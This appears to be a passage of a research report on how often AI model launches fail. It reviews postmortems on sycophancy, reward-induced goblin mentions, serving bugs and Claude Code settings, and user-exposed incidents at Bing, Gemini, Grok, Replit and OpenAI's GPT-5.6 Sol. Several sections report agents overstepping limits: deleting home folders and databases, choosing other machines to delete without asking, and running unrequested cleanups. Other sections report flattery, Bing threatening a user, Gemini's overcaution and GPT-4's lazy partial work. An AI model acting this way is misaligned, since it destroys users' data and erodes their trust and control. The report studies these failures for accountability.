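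The goblin problem is hard to count. It was a surprise in GPT-5.1, but the staff testing GPT-5.5 knew about it. One reward also caused it in several models, so treating those cases as independent failures of testing would overstate the evidence.

### An experiment with goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when behavior learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They trained separate copies of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of four behaviors under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. One of the behaviors was mentioning goblins. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no added system prompt, which they treat as the model's default personality.

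Behavior learned under a prompt close to the default, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to spread widely. The further the training prompt was from the default, the more the behavior tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The order of training mattered too. In one test, Zhao and colleagues compared the goblin rate under the prompt used in training with the average rate under other prompts. The gap was 63.5 percentage points when they trained the model only under that prompt, but 4.8 points when they first trained it on goblins with no system prompt. OpenAI's problem was similar in that creatures had got into general fine-tuning data as well as the Nerdy training. But it began with a reward, while Zhao and colleagues trained the model on examples in these tests. No one outside OpenAI knows how different the Nerdy prompt was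 from the default in GPT-5.1.

### Why one took days and the other took months

The GPT-4o update reached all users over two days and changed the tone of ordinary conversations, so users complained quickly. OpenAI could also compare it with the previous version. Mentions of goblins were scattered, and they became more common over several generations of models that differed in many other ways. OpenAI says that no test score collapsed and no training metric jumped. A "little goblin" was also harmless, so there was less reason to hurry, and OpenAI retired Nerdy about four months after the first check.

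How quickly the problem was found depended mostly on how visible the behavior was, which is not reassuring. If a reward had instead made the models slightly too confident about drug doses, the change could have been just as faint and taken just as long to find. It might have taken longer, because misplaced confidence has no telltale word like "goblin" that staff can search for.

Both faults came from rewarding something reasonable, either answers that users liked or a playful style. Tests missed the side effects for somewhat different reasons. Sycophancy was a known risk, and a test for it would have had a fair chance of catching the problem in the April update. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins before they appeared in a model's outputs. Finding that kind of fault requires comparing a new model's outputs with an old one's and looking for any unexplained difference, which is closer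 to what OpenAI eventually did. OpenAI later began searching for conversations in which users' mood soured, which it uses to find misbehavior and not as a reward. This search would help with some unforeseen faults but would be less useful against flattery, since many people enjoy it.

### Which problems get a postmortem

OpenAI published both accounts when the public was already discussing the problems. After the first short post on GPT-4o, Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", thought it more notable that OpenAI had posted anything, and added that several journalists had contacted him about the story. The full postmortem came two days later. On April 28, 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the no-goblins instruction, which OpenAI had published with the code for Codex, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. OpenAI had obviously investigated the problem earlier, but the attention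 probably affected when it published the explanation, and perhaps whether it did.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI noticed the o4-mini rollback of June 2025, which got a short entry in the release notes. Anthropic has also published postmortems, mainly on faults in serving and product settings. A count of postmortems, like a count of release notes, therefore depends on what developers disclose. It also can't show what share of problems come from training, because developers may find some causes easier or less embarrassing to write about than others.

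In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had regarded the episode as similar to misbehavior it had already described. The same article notes that the European Union code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki posts did not fit cleanly into either category.

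OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company now aims to publish sooner, even if it hasn't fully explained or fixed the behavior. This could bring out cases that would make poor postmortems because they have no clear explanation. But the framework is voluntary, and at least one of the six reports concerns an unreleased model, so it doesn't count toward the base rate.

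Even problems that get a postmortem are hard to compare. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) points out that people called the GPT-4o episode a sycophancy problem, an alignment failure, reward hacking and over-optimization, and proposes a standard 13-section report modeled on medical case reports. OpenAI's two postmortems would benefit from a standard format. The GPT-4o postmortem describes the tests in detail but doesn't report how often the model flattered people, while the goblin postmortem gives many percentages but almost nothing about how GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were tested. Outsiders can't rerun the training to check either explanation. They learned about the Slack channel on sycophancy about seven months after the update, and only because employees talked to reporters.

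## Postmortems of faults in serving and product settings

A model can start giving worse answers even if its weights haven't changed. When someone sends a message to Claude, the product combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and attaches settings such as how long the model should reason. A router then picks a server. The server uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program called a sampler picks one. The server repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights determine only the probabilities, so a mistake at any other step can make a sound model's answers worse.

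### Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped in late August. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Two of the bugs affected only the TPUs.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 (fix reached Amazon Bedrock by September 18) | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
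| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Not published |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku, to September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

The routing bug sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window of up to 1 million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers, and Anthropic didn't explain why. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to them, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later.

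These percentages understate how many people the bug affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others. The bug hardly affected customers who used Claude through Google's Vertex AI, where it reached fewer than 0.0004% of requests. One of them wrote on Hacker News that they had never noticed any decline. That report and other users' complaints about Sonnet 4 could both have been accurate.

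The stray characters came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The dropped tokens were the hardest fault to diagnose. Claude's sampler considers only the most probable tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the sampler sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs, and it added a workaround. This happened because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens first. In August 2025, engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding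 a fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "located" 3% and everything else 2%. If "Paris" drops out and the sampler rescales the rest, "located" rises to 60% and assorted odd words share the other 40%, even though the model's weights still produce the 95% probability for "Paris". With the real bug, the same prompt could also work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

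### Why the evaluations missed the serving bugs

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also test it by hand, and a small "canary" group of users gets it first. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

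Chance variation in test scores can hide a routing fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, a test score can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a 500-question test with a usual score of 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points (one standard deviation). A test that bypasses the live routing system can't detect a routing bug. Anthropic's promised remedies included more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its production systems.

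Users noticed problems that the evaluations had missed, but their reports were hard to use because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two.

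On September 9, 35 days after the routing bug began, Anthropic described that bug and the dropped tokens in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find both problems. The entry doesn't mention the stray characters, although Anthropic had rolled back their cause a week earlier.

Status pages are a poor place to count such cases, because the titles of entries don't distinguish worse answers from failed requests. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from November 27, reports only failed requests, so it describes an outage, although its title could also describe a decline in quality.

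### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes the second episode. It traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model, not to chips or routing. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which programmers use to call the same models directly.

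One change was to Claude's effort setting, which controls how long it reasons. Longer reasoning generally produces better answers. Anthropic had set effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort, so Anthropic made medium the default on March 4. It explained the change inside the program and, in a release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

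Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people did not change it. On April 7 the company reversed the change, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

That date is too early for some affected users. arknill, an independent blogger, checked 36 claims about the episode against public records and confirmed most of them, but found that Anthropic restored high effort in two stages, with Pro and Max subscribers getting it back only around April 21. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* supports this, since the release note it copies lists high as the new default for those plans. For Max subscribers, the lower default therefore lasted about 48 days, not 34, and continued past April 20, the date by which Anthropic said it had resolved everything.

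On March 26, Anthropic made another change, which was meant to save users time and money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see on each new turn why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without any record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

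On April 16, Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, as Anthropic had disclosed at launch, and the line was one of several attempts to shorten its output. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and had found no harm. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

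The 3% figure comes from one evaluation, which Anthropic didn't name, and the company said the limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The figure is reasonable evidence that the limit did some damage, but not that Claude Code became 3% worse at programming.

### Why the Claude Code tests failed

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle, which are common in ordinary work but easy to leave out of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

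Many Anthropic employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The company promised to move more of them to the public build, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its coding agent six months earlier, when it moved all its staff to the setup outside users had.

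Anthropic's promises from September would probably not have helped in April. Continuous tests of the servers would have found nothing wrong, because the servers were working properly.

Release notes would not have revealed most of this either. arknill found no entry in the 3,285-line changelog for the introduction or removal of the reasoning bug or the length limit. Anthropic's changelog for April 16 does list a change as small as how the program displays blank lines. The postmortem is therefore the main record of both faults. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that it did not appear until roughly seven weeks after the first change.

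### OpenAI's Codex and the GPT-5.5 report

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), which describes a week its engineers spent looking for the cause of growing complaints after the launch of GPT-5-Codex, a coding model. They found several smaller problems rather than one large fault. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. Answers also got less accurate when the program repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space.

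But one of their findings was about the model itself. When GPT-5-Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts it halfway. OpenAI planned to train this out of later models. So a single wave of complaints can have causes both in the weights and outside them. (GPT-5-Codex is a coding variant, so neither fault enters the count of flagship models.)

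The evidence for a similar problem with GPT-5.5 is much weaker. Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes May 2026 posts on X in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, reportedly said the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance in Codex. *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) describes a screenshot of one of the posts. Both accounts are second-hand, and according to Editor J no postmortem followed. Even if the quotations are accurate, they don't identify the two issues, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 had misbehaved or had only become less capable. The count excludes this case.

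### Whether these faults belong in the count

The argument for including these faults is that users experienced them, whatever the cause. Willison (2026) wrote that the models "were not to blame" for the April episode, but that the problems were real and directly affected users. These were also failures of testing, since Anthropic tested the length limit for weeks and approved it.

However, the model itself was sound, so a copy of its weights would not have carried any of these faults. Someone who ran Opus 4.6 on their own servers would have avoided both the reasoning bug and the lower default. They might well have made their own serving mistakes, but Anthropic's record is a poor guide to how many.

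Most of these faults did not come from a launch, so they are hard to count in a failure rate for launches. The three bugs of 2025 affected as many as five models. Counting all five as failed launches would make their testing look bad because of errors introduced afterward. A model that stays on sale for two years also has more time to be affected by a server bug than one its developer retires after six months, regardless of the quality of either model.

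This report therefore lists product-layer faults separately from the main count, so readers can include or exclude them. A fault belongs in the separate list if the same weights would not show the behavior when served correctly and without the faulty setting or instruction. Each fault counts once, however many models it affects, and its delay starts at the change that introduced it. If the weights contributed, as they did with the goblins, the case stays in the main count. Cases whose cause the developer hasn't disclosed also stay there, which probably makes the main count somewhat too high.

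Only two of Anthropic's six faults, the stray characters and the cleared reasoning that made Claude repeat itself, clearly fit the definition of a behavioral problem. The routing bug, the dropped tokens and the length limit are harder to tell apart from a loss of ability. The lower effort setting was a deliberate choice that Anthropic announced, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as that model's default. The lower setting was a fault in April mainly because Anthropic had underestimated how much users would mind. The two postmortems thus add two faults to the separate line on a strict reading of the definition and six on a generous one.

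The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time and the unauthorized edit that made Grok bring up politics in unrelated conversations are also faults in serving or product settings. This category is based on cause, not severity, and a single sentence in a system prompt can do more harm than a badly chosen training reward.

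## Problems first exposed by users and journalists

Developers decide what goes into release notes and postmortems, but they can't stop users from posting screenshots. Many of the best-known failures since late 2022 became public that way, and the developer usually responded within days. User posts and news stories are good evidence of when a problem surfaced, but not of how often it happened, because outsiders can't count the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

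### Early cases, 2022 to 2024

On November 15, 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Scientists soon posted examples of confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space and invented papers credited to real researchers. Meta closed the demo on November 17 but left the weights available for download. The count excludes Galactica because it was a specialized model. It also came out two weeks before ChatGPT, and Meta had warned users that it could make things up.

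Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group on February 7, 2023. Over the following week, users posted conversations in which it insisted that the year was 2022, scolded people who corrected it, and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. On February 16, the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft had already said that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead the model to respond in a tone the company did not intend. It capped conversations at five turns on February 17, ten days after launch, and began loosening the cap four days later.

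Before launching Bing's chatbot, Microsoft tested an earlier version, called Sydney, on users in India and elsewhere. In November 2022 one of them complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. It isn't clear whether anyone in charge of the launch read the post. If someone did, Microsoft ignored a warning, and Bing's hostility should not have come as a surprise.

Bing Chat also shows how hard it can be to assign blame when one company runs another's model. On March 14, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on it. But Microsoft had added its own instructions and search system, and GPT-4 did not become notorious for hostility when it reached ChatGPT. The early version of GPT-4 that Bing Chat used may have been partly responsible, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of Microsoft's additions.

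This report counts a problem against the model's developer if the same behavior appears when the developer serves the model itself, or if other evidence suggests that the model's weights are the cause. Otherwise, the problem counts against the company running the product. Bing Chat's problem therefore counts against Microsoft, which is not one of the five developers in the main count. Readers who suspect that the weights were the cause can add one problem to GPT-4's record.

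The same rule applies to Replit, whose coding agent runs on other developers' models. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. A model that ignores such an instruction is probably faulty itself, but Replit had also given it access to live data. The rule favors developers that sell mainly through other companies, because it attributes failures to those companies.

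OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023. By the end of the month, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy. When they asked for a whole program, it would write part of one and leave comments telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on December 7. It said that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness was not intentional. On January 25, 2024, 80 days after the announcement, it released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to finish tasks more thoroughly.

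OpenAI never explained the cause in detail. One popular theory was that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Developer Rob Lynch got slightly shorter answers when he told the model it was December, but another researcher could not reproduce the result. The case still counts because OpenAI acknowledged the behavior and the complaint was about work the model could do.

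Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot on February 1, 2024, and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. Around February 20, users began posting Gemini's pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers as people of color, along with examples of it refusing to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22. The next day, Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become far more cautious than intended. It began restoring images of people at the end of August.

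"Tuned" could refer to training or to words that the software added to each request. Google didn't say which, so the case stays in the main count. A strict count of flagship launches might omit it, because the pictures came from a separate image model that Google had added to the app.

### Grok, 2025 and 2026

xAI's Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies in public when users mention it. On May 14, 2025, it began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours. xAI blamed the unauthorized prompt edit, which someone had made early that morning, and undid it. As well as publishing Grok's prompts, it promised stricter reviews of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring. The model, Grok 3, had been public for almost three months, so the episode has little to do with testing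 before launch.

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily restricted the account. On July 12, the company apologized and said an update to the software behind the account had been live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it imitated extremists when it replied to them. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause. By that account, the case belongs with the product-layer faults, although a model that will praise Hitler because its instructions favor bluntness arguably also has a weakness in its weights.

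xAI launched Grok 4 the day after those posts. Users soon found that when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had said. Asked for its surname, it could answer "Hitler", because it searched the web and found coverage of the earlier episode. xAI acknowledged both problems on July 15, six days after the launch, and changed the system prompt. This case got far less attention than the July 8 posts, but it is much better evidence for the base rate, since the behavior arrived with a new flagship model.

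Around Christmas 2025, X gave users an easy way to edit posted pictures with Grok. People began replying to photos of women with requests to put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images sexualized children. News coverage grew in early January. On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tried again afterward still got sexualized images from most of their requests.

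xAI had advertised Grok as permissive, so the company may have intended some of this. The edits count because xAI's own rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people. They weren't jailbreaks either, since a single plain request was often enough. But they followed a new feature rather than the launch of a flagship model, so they add a grave problem to the record without clearly adding a failed launch.

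### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, 2026, after the US administration asked the company to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The release included an "ultra" mode, in which Sol works harder and delegates parts of a task to other models.

The next day, the investor Matt Shumer wrote on X that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he had been using ultra mode in Codex for a cleanup task. A secondary agent that was supposed to review the work put the wrong folder in a deletion command and was erasing his home folder when Shumer stopped it.

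*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two more developers who reported losses within days. Joey Kudish said Sol had finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup he had never requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to another agent, which began deleting files from his home folder. He had backups. Bruno Lemos lost a live production database. His screenshot showed a message from Sol that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables.

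On July 16, a week after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI confirmed the problem in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that, most commonly, the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without its protections. The model then tried to set up a temporary directory by changing `$HOME`, the setting that stores the location of the user's home directory. It made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory instead.

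On a Mac or Linux computer, programs find the user's personal folder by looking up `HOME`, an environment variable (a named value). If Anna's folder is `/Users/anna`, the computer replaces `$HOME` in any command with `/Users/anna`. A programmer who wants to test software without touching Anna's real settings can temporarily set `HOME` to an empty folder, such as `/tmp/test`, run the test, and then delete the folder.

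The command `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes whatever folder `HOME` is set to at that moment, along with its contents, without moving anything to the Trash. If the temporary value no longer applies, perhaps because the agent has opened a new terminal session, the command deletes `/Users/anna`. Sottiaux did not give the exact sequence of commands, so this is only one way the mistake could happen.

The explanation doesn't cover Lemos's data loss, which came from a test that emptied a database and had nothing to do with `$HOME`. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the deletions "almost always" happened in full-access mode without the protections, but OpenAI had said only "most commonly".

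Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent asks for approval before it edits files outside the project's workspace or runs commands that need the network. Full access removes those limits. A separate feature, auto review, checks high-risk actions and can reject them, but it was also off in the typical case.

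Several programmers commenting on Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) called the victims careless for giving an agent so much power. But OpenAI's Sottiaux, quoted on the same page, said that the system should not behave this way even in full-access mode. Some users may also have turned that mode on by accident. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that OpenAI later removed a way to turn it on unintentionally.

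In July, OpenAI said it was changing its standing instructions to the model, steering users toward safer settings, and adding safeguards to the software around the model. By August 20, six weeks after the launch, Codex checked the target of any deletion command before running it, according to Renascence. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI had told the agent not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` and had added safety training through reinforcement learning, though it isn't clear which model received the training.

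Sottiaux had promised a detailed postmortem "in the coming days". The August explanation, about five weeks later, may be that postmortem. The two second-hand accounts of it describe the cause and the fixes, but not how many people were affected or why OpenAI's tests had missed the error. Without those details, outsiders can learn much less from it than from Anthropic's two postmortems.

OpenAI said that the deletions happened "extremely rarely" but published no rate. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, points out that a few users' posts can't establish one. The problem could be extremely rare even if most victims never post about it, contrary to what one Slashdot commenter argued. If people ran Codex ten million times in a week and 100 of those runs deleted users' files, the rate would be one in 100,000, and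 there would still be enough victims for a news story.

### What OpenAI knew before the deletions

OpenAI had described the general tendency two weeks before the public release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26 when a small group of partners got access, warned that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, although the absolute rates were low. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found.) The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the public launch, repeated the warning and advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

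One of OpenAI's tests gave the model a coding task in a workspace that already contained someone else's changes, and checked whether the model left them alone. Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. If those scores are shares of cases, the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. The test was deliberately difficult, so neither figure shows how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6. After the deletions, it changed the instructions again.

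OpenAI also simulated how its own staff would use Sol. It had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue the same coding sessions from the same points, then used an automated monitor to grade the results from 0 to 4. OpenAI's scale differs from the four-level scale used here. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did. That level covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when staff actually used the model.

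In one of those real sessions, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. Kudish and Shumer reported very similar behavior, though the person affected here was an OpenAI employee.

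OpenAI already knew that Sol overstepped and sometimes destroyed data, and had said so in the system card, so strictly speaking the problem did not surface only after release. But the card doesn't mention the `$HOME` error, and a general warning about overreach would not lead most users to expect that the model might erase their home folder.

The case fits best under the loosest definition, as a problem that the developer disclosed but underestimated. Even that is partly an inference, since OpenAI published neither a predicted rate of deletions nor an actual one. The main evidence is that OpenAI launched the model knowing about the tendency and within six weeks had decided that the existing safeguards weren't enough.

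It could also have tested for this mistake, because coding agents had already made similar ones. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command, quoted in Willison (2025), was meant to remove a few project folders but ended with `~/`, shorthand for the home folder. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported in March that Codex with GPT-5.4 and full access had deleted files from the desktop and several projects. Another user in the thread, who had asked the agent only to tidy a project folder, lost 700 GB.

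These earlier reports make it harder to say how much of the July wave was due to Sol. According to one article in the AI Incident Database's entry, Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, so anyone who lost files after that had an obvious reason to speak up. OpenAI's tests suggest that Sol was somewhat worse than its predecessor, but they don't show that it deleted home folders more often.

### Complaints that no developer confirmed

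GPT-6's flattery, which OpenAI corrected on October 29, is the clearest confirmed case from August to November 2026 involving the GPT-6, Claude Fable, Gemini or Grok models. Users made many other complaints in those months, some more alarming than flattery.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News reactions from that day and the next. One user wrote that the model kept acting without permission, for example by pushing finished code to a shared repository. The user also complained that it had answered two yes-or-no questions with five paragraphs that dealt with only one of them.

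That user suspected "a bad day" but had seen the behavior on several projects and machines. Others defended the model, and one called it "extraordinarily useful". Even The AI Downside, a site devoted to AI's faults, noted that annoyed people are overrepresented in launch-week complaint threads.

Other reports described heavier losses. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) wrote on August 26 that Fable had wiped a development machine and that OpenAI's Codex had then helped reconstruct the files. The user lasertiger blamed GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in damage in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs.

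*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reconstructs an August case from a bug report. A Windows user asked Codex to look through records of earlier sessions, and Codex wrote a command that ran one of the records as a program instead of reading it as text. The record began with OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, which included an example of a command it must never run, `rm -rf $HOME`. The computer ran the example and deleted the user's home folder.

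Vaughan mainly blames the way Codex stored its instructions, but the model also wrote the faulty command. The bug report was still open two weeks later, when Vaughan wrote about it. Vaughan doesn't name the model, so the case can't be attributed to a specific one even if the reconstruction is correct.

All of these reports may be accurate, but one person's account doesn't show whether the model or that person's setup caused the behavior, or whether the behavior recurs. A complaint therefore counts only if the developer confirms it or unconnected people reproduce the behavior. This standard will miss some real problems. Before Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, the complaints about Claude Code looked much like those about Fable 5.1, and the Claude Code complaints turned out to be largely right.

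Other complaints have been partly right. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how Tibo and the Codex team checked reports that GPT-5-Codex had become slower. Across all users, they found no clear slowdown, and the delay before responses had shortened. In a few of the sessions that users had submitted, however, the model was retrying tasks with longer time limits, so those users had waited longer.

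A study reported in July 2023 showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but it gave no evidence that the model had become less capable. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version had nearly always guessed "prime" and the newer one "not prime", so neither was much good at the task.

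Excluding unconfirmed complaints makes the count too low by an unknown amount. Including them all would be worse, because someone says almost every popular new model is a step backward. The rate would then be close to 100% for every developer and would mostly measure how much people talk about new models.

### Why some failures get noticed

Nearly every famous case above produced an image or a quotation that made sense on its own, such as a picture of a Black Nazi soldier or a screenshot of a chatbot praising Hitler. GPT-4's laziness is the exception, and it became known because so many people ran into it. If a model gave slightly worse debt advice to people who wrote poor English, no single conversation would look wrong, and a journalist would need hundreds of them to have a story.

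A product's popularity matters as much. Suppose two models share a fault that appears once in a million conversations, and one in 100 people who see it post about it. A product with 500 million conversations a day would produce five posts a day. One with 200,000 would produce a post about every 500 days, and the developer may well have retired the model by then. The public record would include a scandal about the first model only, even though both have the same fault.

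Outsiders can also find problems more easily when a product's output is public. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly answer in private, so outsiders usually see a bad answer only if a user shares it. Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders can count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. No outsider could have made that estimate from private chats. Public output probably explains part of Grok's prominence here, but not all of it, because xAI also gave Grok looser instructions than its competitors gave their models.

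Being well known also helps. Roose had a newspaper column, and OpenAI's president contacted Shumer personally to offer help, according to Ticong. People who write privately to a company may reach it earlier without leaving a public record. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails Sam Altman received in March 2025 put ChatGPT's new behavior "on our radar". The public row over GPT-4o's flattery did not begin until late April.

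Heavy news coverage can make a problem look larger than the evidence supports. Ticong found three developers who said that Sol had destroyed their data. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), the incidents "affected users globally". That may be true, but further articles about the same three people would not be evidence for it. Counting news stories would therefore exaggerate the famous problems, and even a careful count of separate problems would miss many that received little attention.

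## What incident databases can and cannot count

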